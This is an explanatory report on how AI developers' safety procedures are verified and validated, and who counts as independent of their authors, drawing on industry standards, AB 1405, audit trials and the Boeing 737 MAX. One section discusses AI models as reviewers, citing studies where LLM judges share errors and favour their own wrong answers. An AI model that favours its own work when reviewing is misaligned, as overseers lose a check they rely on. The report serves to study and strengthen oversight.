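# Independent validation of AI safety procedures by staff who did not write them

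## Safety procedures at AI companies and the ways of checking them

Companies that train advanced AI models have safety procedures, which are written steps that staff must follow to find, limit or respond to a risk from a model. These procedures cover work such as testing whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or deciding whether to release it to the public. In independent validation, someone who neither wrote the procedure nor is responsible for its success checks whether the steps would achieve their purpose if staff followed them. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

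### Where a procedure sits

A developer's safety procedures fall under its safety framework, a top-level policy on which risks the developer tracks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework. All twelve frameworks include protections for released models and some form of oversight. Nine include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Only seven include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities.

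A safety framework leaves the details of employees' work to procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A procedure has to specify how many questions staff should put to the model and how many right answers amount to "meaningful help". According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, the company uses tests as proxies for the real danger and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold.

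As staff follow the procedures, they produce records such as test logs, scores, approvals and incident files, which they condense into internal reports for decision-makers. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, one report at the company covers what the model can do and another covers the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both and advises top management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky an activity is.

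Finally, AI companies publish reports. OpenAI issues a "system card" with test results when it launches a model. Anthropic publishes a broader assessment every three to six months. According to the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) takes up more than sixty pages. But readers of these reports cannot directly observe the procedure that produced the numbers, and some of the text may be redacted.

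The frameworks at the top of this chain change often. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Any such change can make a procedure further down the chain out of date, even if nobody has edited that procedure.

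### Four examples, and who writes them

The most familiar safety procedure is the dangerous-capability test, in which staff give a model a fixed set of tasks, score its answers and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. OpenAI runs automated tests of this kind before deployment and considers the results alongside slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

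AI companies also have procedures for deciding when to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research in isolated computing environments, practical use by employees, and availability to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage, and the company reports that it has held models back when it needed more time to meet its standards. Such a procedure must specify what evidence the reviewers see and who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

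Other procedures protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's (2026) change log for its framework includes an October 2024 plan under which nobody would have standing high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to confirm the request on a hardware security device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the task required.

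Incident response is what a company does after something goes wrong. Under the plan OpenAI outlines, a report may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and alert the right teams. Investigators then look for the root cause and contain the damage, and the company works out whether it must tell the authorities.

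Developers publish their frameworks far more readily than the working documents that support them, so outsiders have to infer who writes the working documents. The authors seem mostly to be the specialists who do the work. OpenAI's own team develops or adopts the capability tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house subject experts carry out the risk assessments and draft the Risk Report, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve. OpenAI's head of preparedness, chief information security officer and general counsel are among those who may propose changes to its governance framework. Anyone who made a choice that a procedure records, for example by picking the passing score in a meeting, is also one of its authors, even if someone else wrote the text.

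### Verification and validation

Suppose a developer's release procedure is to ask the model 200 biology questions and add safeguards before release if it answers at least 70% correctly. Staff run the test, and the model answers 132 questions (66%) correctly. The developer then prepares to release it without adding the safeguards.

Verification is checking that people followed a procedure, or that a product matches its written specification. Here a verifier would go through the logs to check that staff asked all 200 questions of the version that the company is about to release, and that they marked the answers against the agreed key. The verifier would also check that 132 out of 200 is 66%, and that 66% is below 70%. If so, staff followed the procedure correctly and it passes.

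Validation is checking that a procedure, if followed, achieves its purpose. The purpose here is to make sure that a model with dangerous biological ability gets safeguards, and on that point the result is much less comfortable. The 200 questions are a sample from all the questions of this kind that the developer could have asked. The model's true score is the share it would get right over the whole pool, and a sample gives only an estimate of it. If the questions are a random draw, the usual 95% interval is

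0.66 ± 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 0.66 ± 0.066,

or about 59% to 73%. The threshold lies inside that range. A model with a true score of exactly 70% would get 132 or fewer right about one time in eight. So the true score may be above the line, and the procedure has no rule for a result that is too close to call.

A validator could suggest using 600 questions, which would bring the top of the interval just below 70% if the share of right answers stayed the same. Or the developer could keep the 200 questions and add safeguards whenever the interval reaches the threshold, which would happen at about 127 or more right answers. The first change would take more testing time, and the second would add safeguards to some models that turn out not to need them.

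The arithmetic is easier to check than the rest of the procedure. Adding questions would not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model may do well on a written quiz and still be of little use to someone struggling with a failed experiment, or do badly on the quiz and still help with the experiment. Validators also have to ask why the threshold is 70% rather than 50%, whether the safeguards would stop a determined user, and how hard staff tried to get good answers out of the model. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts and software tools may bring out more ability later. If that is right, the model's real ability is more likely to be above the measured 66% than below it.

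Real developers have also had unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet classified the model at that level, but tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that the model did meet the threshold. If the company had waited for a clear result, the model would have had weaker protection during those weeks. OpenAI's governance framework mentions earlier cases in which the company treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. The passage describes past practice and does not commit the company to repeating it, but the same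 approach would mean adding the safeguards at 66% in the invented case.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its framework describes both kinds of defect. The company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. This is a verification defect because it concerns whether staff kept to the rule, though Anthropic also called the old definition of the interval ambiguous and clarified it in the next version. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. This is a validation defect because staff could have met every deadline and still underestimated the model.

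Another item in the same review is harder to classify. The old framework required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and the tests in one subject area were not designed to establish that margin. This was a failure to follow the rule, but Anthropic added that its techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind, so the rule required something its staff could not do. A verifier would have recorded a breach and perhaps told the staff to comply, but recognizing that the rule itself needed to change requires validation.

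### Evaluation, audit and peer review

People also use several other words for checking, often interchangeably. A model evaluation, such as the 200 questions, is a test of the model. The 66% result is a fact about the model and doesn't show whether the procedure around it is any good. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, likewise uses the term for a range of methods of assessing the risks from models. So an outside laboratory that runs its own tests on a model has not thereby validated the developer's procedure, though its results can be strong evidence for whoever does. If the laboratory put harder questions to the invented model and found that it could guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, that would give reason to doubt the 70% rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly provides for periodic "deeper dives" to validate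 the quick automated tests on which the company relies from one release to the next.

An audit is a formal check of an organisation's practices against stated criteria. An internal audit unit is part of the company but reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. An outside auditor belongs to a separate organisation. Whether an audit is verification or validation depends on the criteria. The invented company passes if the criterion is that the developer follows its own release procedure, but fails if the criterion is that decisions take account of measurement error.

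NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, would have auditors do both verification and validation. Its proposed questions include whether a system's controls and performance are as claimed, whether the system is fit for purpose, and whether its risks are sufficiently reduced. (The agency uses "independent evaluation" more broadly, to include audits.) It also records a commenter's view that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. That would push auditors towards verification, since "did they ask 200 questions?" has a yes-or-no answer and "is 70% the right line?" mostly does not.

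Anthropic separates verification from validation. Roughly once a year, it commissions an outside review to verify whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its framework, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its framework also provides for outside reviewers of Risk Reports, who judge how strong the reasoning is and where they disagree with it. This is much closer to validation. A company could do well in the yearly review even if the outside reviewers found the reasoning in its Risk Reports weak.

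In peer review, people with expertise similar to the author's criticize the work but do not certify it. Anthropic asks for this kind of internal feedback on each draft Risk Report before the report goes up for approval, to find weak methods and gaps in the analysis. In the invented case, a colleague who knows some statistics might well notice that the procedure has no rule for close results, but the author could still leave the procedure unchanged.

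Company documents do not always keep to these distinctions. OpenAI writes that it validates its security controls through measures that include penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Penetration testing checks whether the controls work, while certification is mainly a comparison with a written standard. When a developer announces that somebody has validated or audited a procedure, it helps to know what that person examined and what they compared it with.

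None of these definitions specifies who does the work. Anthropic reviewed its own first year and judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. In the invented case, the person who chose the 70% threshold could recheck the logs as well as anyone, but might never think to question the threshold. A newcomer would be more likely to question it, but might not know why it was chosen. The remaining questions are who should check a safety procedure and what they need from the developer to do it properly.

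## Who counts as independent of the author

A colleague at the next desk, the head of another department and a foreign laboratory could all meet the basic definition of an independent reviewer, though few people would trust them equally. Other hazardous industries have had written rules on reviewer independence since at least 1970. Some specify how far removed the reviewer must be from the author, within or outside the company. Others address how the author's side could still influence the reviewer.

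### Another person, another department, another organisation

For the invented developer that asks its model 200 biology questions and adds safeguards at a score of 70%, the least independent reviewer would be someone else on the author's testing team. She may catch some mistakes, but she has the same boss and deadline as the author, and probably the same ideas about what makes a good test. A reviewer from another department has a different boss but still works for a company that earns money when the model is released. A reviewer from another organisation gets no salary from the developer, but the developer may pay that organisation's fee and decide whether to hire it again.

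Distance from the developers also slows checking. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a study of how NASA and its contractors checked the shuttle's software, reports the US Air Force's experience that findings take longer to reach the developers when the checking team is further from their daily work. In-house checkers also need less time to learn the system. At an AI company that releases a model every few months, a distant reviewer's most important finding could arrive after the release.

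Working outside the organization does not guarantee independence. If the head of the testing team hires an outside laboratory, tells it which parts of the procedure to examine and edits its report, the laboratory may be less independent than an internal auditor who reports to the board.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation from the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, divides independence into three kinds. An annex to the 2004 edition sets them out (IEEE, 2005); the current edition is IEEE (2025). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* describes the agency's own checking programme in the same three terms.

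Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development work and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own test tools or, if they share the developers' tools, first make sure that those tools do not hide errors. If the script that marks the 200 biology answers counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the model may know far more than its score shows. A reviewer who reruns the script will get the same 132 right answers and may conclude that the result is sound.

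Managerial independence means reviewers belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. In the invented case, a reviewer with this freedom could ignore the logs and spend the whole review on the 70% threshold.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for the review. Otherwise a team that is running late can spend the review budget on its own work, and the review may stop early without anyone deciding to stop it.

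The annex describes five common arrangements and rates each on all three kinds of independence:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A lead contractor manages both development and checking | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
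| Internal | The developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not do the work | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff work alongside the team and mainly check that it follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Under this scheme, the feedback that Anthropic's staff give on draft Risk Reports is internal at best. It can still be useful, since insiders know where to look. But IEEE warns that internal reviewers can miss an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it, and that peer pressure may make them less aggressive.

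The ratings involve some judgment. IEEE gives the modified form the top rating for financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Research Council was more doubtful about the same arrangement, because the checkers and the developers get their direction and funding from the same organisation. The council also found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence but not financial independence. The office reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its money for this work. An AI company could easily create the same problem by having its reviewers report to the board while the head of research controls their budget.

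### Rules that set the distance

The US nuclear industry has one of the oldest written rules on independent checking. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* dates from 1970 and lists eighteen quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Under Criterion III, the people who check a design must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but they "may be from the same organization". They can review the design, repeat the calculation by another method or run a suitable test.

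Criterion III also applies to the acceptance criteria for inspections and tests, which are the nuclear counterpart of the 70% threshold. So at a nuclear power plant, someone other than the person who chose the passing mark would have to check it. The appendix is less strict about written procedures in general. Criterion VI requires authorized personnel to review them for adequacy but does not expressly exclude the author.

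To protect them from pressure from above, quality assurance staff must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Inspectors must not have done the work they inspect, and auditors must have no direct responsibilities in the area they audit.

The appendix allows colleagues from the same company to check a reactor designer's work, but it is part of a licensing system. Applicants must describe their quality assurance programme in the safety reports they submit with their applications, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can reject those applications. An AI developer that copied Criterion III without a similar outside regulator would be copying only part of the arrangement.

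Criterion III requires the same minimum separation for every design the appendix covers, although the overall amount of control depends on an item's importance to safety. In July 2026 the commission proposed a voluntary alternative with more explicit grading. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the new criteria would set out how applicants should match quality assurance requirements to each component's contribution to risk.

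Several other industries require more separation as the possible harm grows. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets such requirements for whoever assesses whether a system is safe enough. If the worst outcome is a minor injury, the assessor need only be a different person. If the system could kill one person, the assessor must be a different person or come from a different department, depending on the circumstances. If it could kill several, the assessor must come from a different department or a different organisation, and if it could kill very many, from a different organisation. A new technology, a complex design or a lack of experience with similar systems is a reason to choose the more distant assessor where the standard allows either.

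Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D according to how badly people could get hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The standard has four levels of independence for its "confirmation measures", the checks on whether the safety work is good enough:

- I0: the check is only a recommendation, but if the company does it, a different person must carry it out.
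- I1: a different person must carry it out.
- I2: the checker must come from another team, with a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

For the overall safety assessment, the standard has no requirement at grade A and specifies I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The mention of release authority at I3 is useful for AI companies because a department can look separate on an organisation chart even when the executive who wants to ship the product can overrule it.

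In aviation, DO-178C sets objectives for the software on board an aircraft and requires independence for some of them. For verification, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. Even at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, only 30 of 71 objectives require it. The number falls to 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. A developer of AI models could likewise reserve its independent reviewers for the choices that matter most, such as thresholds, and let the testing team check its own work on minor matters such as spelling.

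NASA similarly chooses which projects need independent checking. *SWE-141*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, requires it for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion, and some cheaper projects with important payloads. The checking organisation must have all three kinds of independence and cannot belong to a company associated with the developer. A project that meets the criteria but gets no central funding must pay for the checking itself or obtain a waiver.

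If frontier model developers followed these scales, many of their procedures would need a reviewer from another organisation. Their frameworks cover biological weapons and other harms that could kill very many people. The technology is also new and complex, which IEC 61508 treats as a reason for greater independence. The comparison is inexact because an engineer can often trace how a brake failure would injure someone, while a badly chosen test threshold could lead to a biological attack only through the decisions of many other people. The scales are also based on what experienced engineers agreed was sensible rather than on experiments measuring how many errors each kind of reviewer finds.

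### Hard cases

A colleague who comments on a draft of the release procedure is still independent if she only points out that it has no rule for a close result. If she proposes 70% as the passing mark and the author adopts it, she becomes one of the procedure's authors, though she could still review the rest, such as who must approve a release. A version history that shows who proposed what would settle most of these cases, but it may not record choices made in meetings.

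Whether the author's manager counts as independent is less clear, because he may not have written any of the procedure. Criterion III in the nuclear appendix excludes those who "performed" the design, which, read literally, would not cover a manager who wrote none of it. The matching rule for the storage of spent nuclear fuel, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), excludes those who "were responsible for the original design", which would normally cover him. The second wording is better for AI companies. A manager who assigned the work, set its deadline and will have to explain any delay is responsible for the procedure's success, so he should not count as independent. He can still approve the procedure, but his approval is a management decision and does not replace a review. The same applies to a chief executive, who ultimately manages everyone.

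Next, suppose a biologist on another team wrote the 200 questions and had nothing to do with the release procedure. She can fairly judge whether the approval steps make sense and whether the procedure handles sampling error properly, but not whether the questions measure dangerous ability, and much of the procedure's value depends on that. California's 2026 law on AI auditors similarly forbids them to evaluate their own work, including any "system, process, control, assessment, or other subject matter" that they materially designed for the company (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An outside laboratory that sells a developer its test and later reviews the procedure around it has the same problem. The developer could have the biologist or the laboratory review the parts they did not build, and find someone else to review the test.

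A reviewer may meet every criterion so far, working in another department with his own tools and budget, and still lose money if he reports a serious defect, because his bonus depends on the launch. The financial independence in IEEE 1012 does not clearly cover this case, because it concerns the review's budget and not the reviewer's pay. The nuclear requirement of independence from cost and schedule comes closer to covering it. AB 1405 bars any auditor with a financial or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.

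Owning shares in the company gives a reviewer a conflict of interest, but a launch bonus is worse because a single finding could decide whether the reviewer gets it. The bonus is also easier to remove, since the company can pay reviewers one that does not depend on any launch. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so a strict rule against them would exclude most internal reviewers, but the company can at least disclose the shares to whoever reads the review.

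### When an AI model writes or checks the procedure

Developers can now use a model to draft a safety procedure and to review it. The employee who gave the instructions and accepted the draft still counts as an author. It is less clear whether a second copy of the model, shown only the finished text, counts as independent. The copy has no bonus at stake, does not report to a manager and has no memory of writing the draft, so in those respects it may look more independent than any colleague.

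A second copy of the drafting model has little technical independence as a checker. Both copies learned from the same data and have the same weights, so the checker may well overlook the same considerations as the drafter. Suppose the drafter leaves one potential defect in five in its draft, and the checker misses one defect in five. If the checker's misses are independent of the drafter's, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the potential defects survive both. If the checker misses half of the defects that the drafter left in, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% survive. The checker still helps, but two and a half times as many defects survive as would if the misses were independent.

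Using a different company's model may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match about a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

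A model may also favour text that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for capability. But *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The preference was harmful when a model favoured its own wrong answer, and stronger models were more likely to do this when they were wrong. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the effect.

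These studies used models that are now old, and most of their tasks had a right answer. There is no answer key for judging whether 70% is a sensible threshold, so it is hard to tell whether a model's preference for its own work is deserved or harmful. It seems safest to treat a review by the same model, or a closely related one, as a check by the author. A review by another developer's model is somewhat better, but it should not replace human review when the risk is serious.

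Models can do more in verification. DO-178C allows a tool to replace the second person in verification if it achieves an equivalent check, and a model could reasonably check the logs and the arithmetic. For harder work, a developer could test the model before relying on it, as with shared tools, by planting known defects in old procedures, such as a missing rule for close results, and counting how many the model finds. The count would give little evidence about kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

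A checking model also lacks managerial independence if the author's team writes its instructions, because the team can steer it away from the threshold or rerun the review until the result is favourable. Someone outside the team should write the instructions and keep a record of every run. A human reviewer who relies heavily on the same model as the author also loses some technical independence, even if she works for another company.

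### When a former author becomes independent

An employee who wrote a procedure may later join internal audit or an outside auditor. Many professions deal with this by requiring a cooling-off period, commonly a year, before people may check work they used to be responsible for.

Under AB 1405, a registered AI auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, during the preceding 12 months, the developer employed that person in a position with "material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject matter of the audit". Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. The rule applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with California law, but not to a developer's ordinary internal reviews.

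Earlier versions of the bill were broader. One would have barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, whatever the job, and from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only until they finish. It also lets a former receptionist audit the company at once, which seems sensible. The change for departing auditors is more worrying, because an auditor who hopes to join the developer soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

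The closest model for internal reviewers is the Global Internal Audit Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. Under these standards, an internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if the auditor was responsible for the activity under review within the previous 12 months. If an AI company followed them, a member of the testing team who moved to internal audit in March could not review the team's procedures until the following March.

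The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened company auditing after the Enron scandal, is often cited alongside these rules, but its one-year period mostly concerns people who move from the auditor to the company. It bars an entire accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. This reduces the risk that auditors will go easy on a former colleague, or that the colleague will know exactly what they check.

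The US Securities and Exchange Commission bars a person who leaves a company and joins its auditor from taking part in the audit of any period during which they worked for the company. An accountant who left in June 2025 could not help audit the 2025 accounts, however late the audit took place, but could work on the 2026 accounts.

This second approach suits AI safety procedures better than a twelve-month rule alone. Procedures can change within months, as Anthropic's framework did in 2026. If a developer replaced the 200-question test with one written from scratch, the author of the old test might have nothing left to defend after three months. But the 70% threshold could stay the same through five versions of the procedure, and the person who chose it would still be judging her own decision whether she reviewed it after thirteen months or three years. A developer could therefore exclude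 former authors from reviewing any of their choices that remain in the current version, however old those choices are.

AB 1405 partly addresses this, because its ban on auditors evaluating their own work has no time limit. But the law defines an "auditor" as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems for others. A former employee who becomes an independent auditor seems to be permanently banned from reviewing her own work. If she joins a large audit firm, it is less clear whether the ban applies, since the firm did not write the procedure. On a narrow reading, she could review her own threshold in the thirteenth month, unless the general rule against conflicts of interest prevented it.

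A minimum period is still useful because former authors have more than their own choices to protect. They may have friends on the old team or be reluctant to embarrass a manager whose reference they need. Those ties probably weaken with time, though a twelve-month cutoff is arbitrary. A former employee who keeps her shares has the same financial interest after a year as on the day she left, so the company or audit firm needs a separate rule for shares that applies until she sells them.

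A longer bar would be a bigger problem where experts are few. Suppose 20 people outside a developer can properly judge its biology tests. They include everyone who left its testing team for audit work in recent years, and four people make that move each year. A one-year bar would exclude 4 of the 20 at any time, and a three-year bar would exclude 12. The remaining eight may be busy or may never have worked inside a frontier developer. AB 1405 also requires the people on an audit to have the necessary expertise between them, so a long bar could leave an auditor unable to meet both the bar and the expertise requirement.

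The bar in AB 1405 is less restrictive than it first appears, because it applies only to a reviewer's former employer. Someone who has just left OpenAI could review Anthropic's procedures the next day if she had no other conflict. But she might bring her old company's assumptions, and if most reviewers trained at the same few developers, they could all overlook the same defect. The bar also need not stop a former author from explaining to the reviewers why she chose 70%, as long as someone else decides whether the reason is good enough.

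## Why someone other than the author should check: the argument and the evidence

All these rules about distance assume that a separate reviewer will find defects that the author would miss. That sounds obvious, but reviews take up the time of people who could be doing other safety work, and hospitals have relied for decades on a kind of double check that seems to achieve little. The argument for a separate reviewer has four premises:

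1. Authors overlook their own errors because they read what they meant to write.
2. Authors have reasons to want their work to pass.
3. A newcomer notices what the text leaves out.
4. A second reader's misses differ enough from the author's to justify the cost.

A company that trusts its staff to be impartial could still want reviews, because honest authors also overlook defects. But if reviewers overlook the same defects as the author, a review adds little beyond formal approval.

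### Authors read what they meant to write

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. One student needed the coordinates of three points, i, j and k, and typed y[i] where the program needed y[j]. The students spent an average of 27 hours on debugging and testing, and every program then had to pass 200 random tests. The error went undetected throughout and later caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. Anyone who already knows what the line should contain can easily read it as correct.

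The students worked alone, so the experiment does not show that another reader would have caught the slip. Experiments on software inspection, in which people read code to look for defects, could in principle settle this, but they tend to compare ways of organising the reviewers. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* studied professional developers building a commercial product. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four), the number of teams (one or two), and whether someone had to repair the defects before the second team started. They did not compare authors with other readers, so the experiment cannot show how much an outsider adds to an author's own check.

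Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, also reports that people find it hard to notice their own mistakes, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. The site summarises other people's work, so it adds little independent support. The premise is plausible and widely believed, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect.

Some evidence goes against this argument. Knight and Leveson asked the students how reliable they thought their programs were. The 21 answers ranged from 75% to 100%, and most programs were more reliable than their authors had expected. Authors can also find serious faults in their own work, as Anthropic's staff did when they reviewed the company's first year under its framework.

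But a general sense of doubt does little to help find a particular error. A student who expects one failure in twenty still has to find the line that causes it. Authors can catch more slips by putting the text aside for a week or working through a checklist, and they should probably do this before any review, since it takes little effort.

Rereading does not help when the error comes from the author's mistaken belief. Four of the 27 students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles. This is true in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Their code did what they intended, so rereading it would not have revealed the error. An author at an AI company who wrongly believes that quiz scores reflect practical ability would likewise approve the invented 70% rule however often she reread it.

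### Authors have reasons to want their work to pass

An author who finds a serious defect in her own procedure has to fix it, tell her manager that the deadline will slip, and perhaps admit that earlier releases relied on a bad test. These consequences may lead even an honest author to stop looking for defects once the result seems acceptable.

The clearest evidence on incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social policies, summarises the trial in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. It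 reports that the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

Plants in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The remeasurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, although only 19% were really in that range. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid auditors only about 24,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

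Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more accurately in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

These results are strong evidence that checkers' incentives affect what they report. They also undermine any simple argument for outside review, because the auditors under the old system already worked for separate organisations, and this did little good while the plants chose and paid them. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the random assignment, the fee or the remeasurement mattered most.

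Independent review is useful even when the people who write AI safety procedures have good motives. Unlike auditors who depend on a factory for business, many of them took the job because they worry about the risks, but good motives give little protection when the pressure comes from the company. Some may even prefer a threshold that is too strict, because it gives their team more influence over releases, and a reviewer is useful in that case too.

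### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how this worked at Boeing in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorized representatives", while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially let Boeing's representatives accept about 40% of the project's certification plans and handed over more as the work went on.

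The aircraft had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

In 2016 one of the authorized representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data, which the committee identified as core factors in both crashes. Boeing employees dismissed some of his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

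A reviewer found the right problem more than two years before the first crash, but his finding did not reach anyone who would act on it. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's technical experts, partly because the FAA had wanted fewer inquiries. Under the managerial independence that IEEE describes, he would have sent his concerns to Boeing and the FAA at the same time.

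The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report with the benefit of hindsight. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General came to a similar view in 2021, concluding that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the representatives were adequately independent. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the office's recommendations.

Giving the whole job to the regulator might not have been enough either. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of recertification after the crashes, when everyone involved knew how much they mattered.

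An AI developer could have the same problem if its internal reviewers reported only to the managers responsible for a launch. The problem would be worse if a regulator relied on those reviewers to monitor the developer.

### What a newcomer notices

Suppose the invented developer's procedure requires staff to test "the final model". The author means the version that customers will use. A new colleague might take it to mean the last version from training, before engineers added the safeguards, and the two versions could get very different scores. The author is unlikely to notice the ambiguity because she already knows which version she meant.

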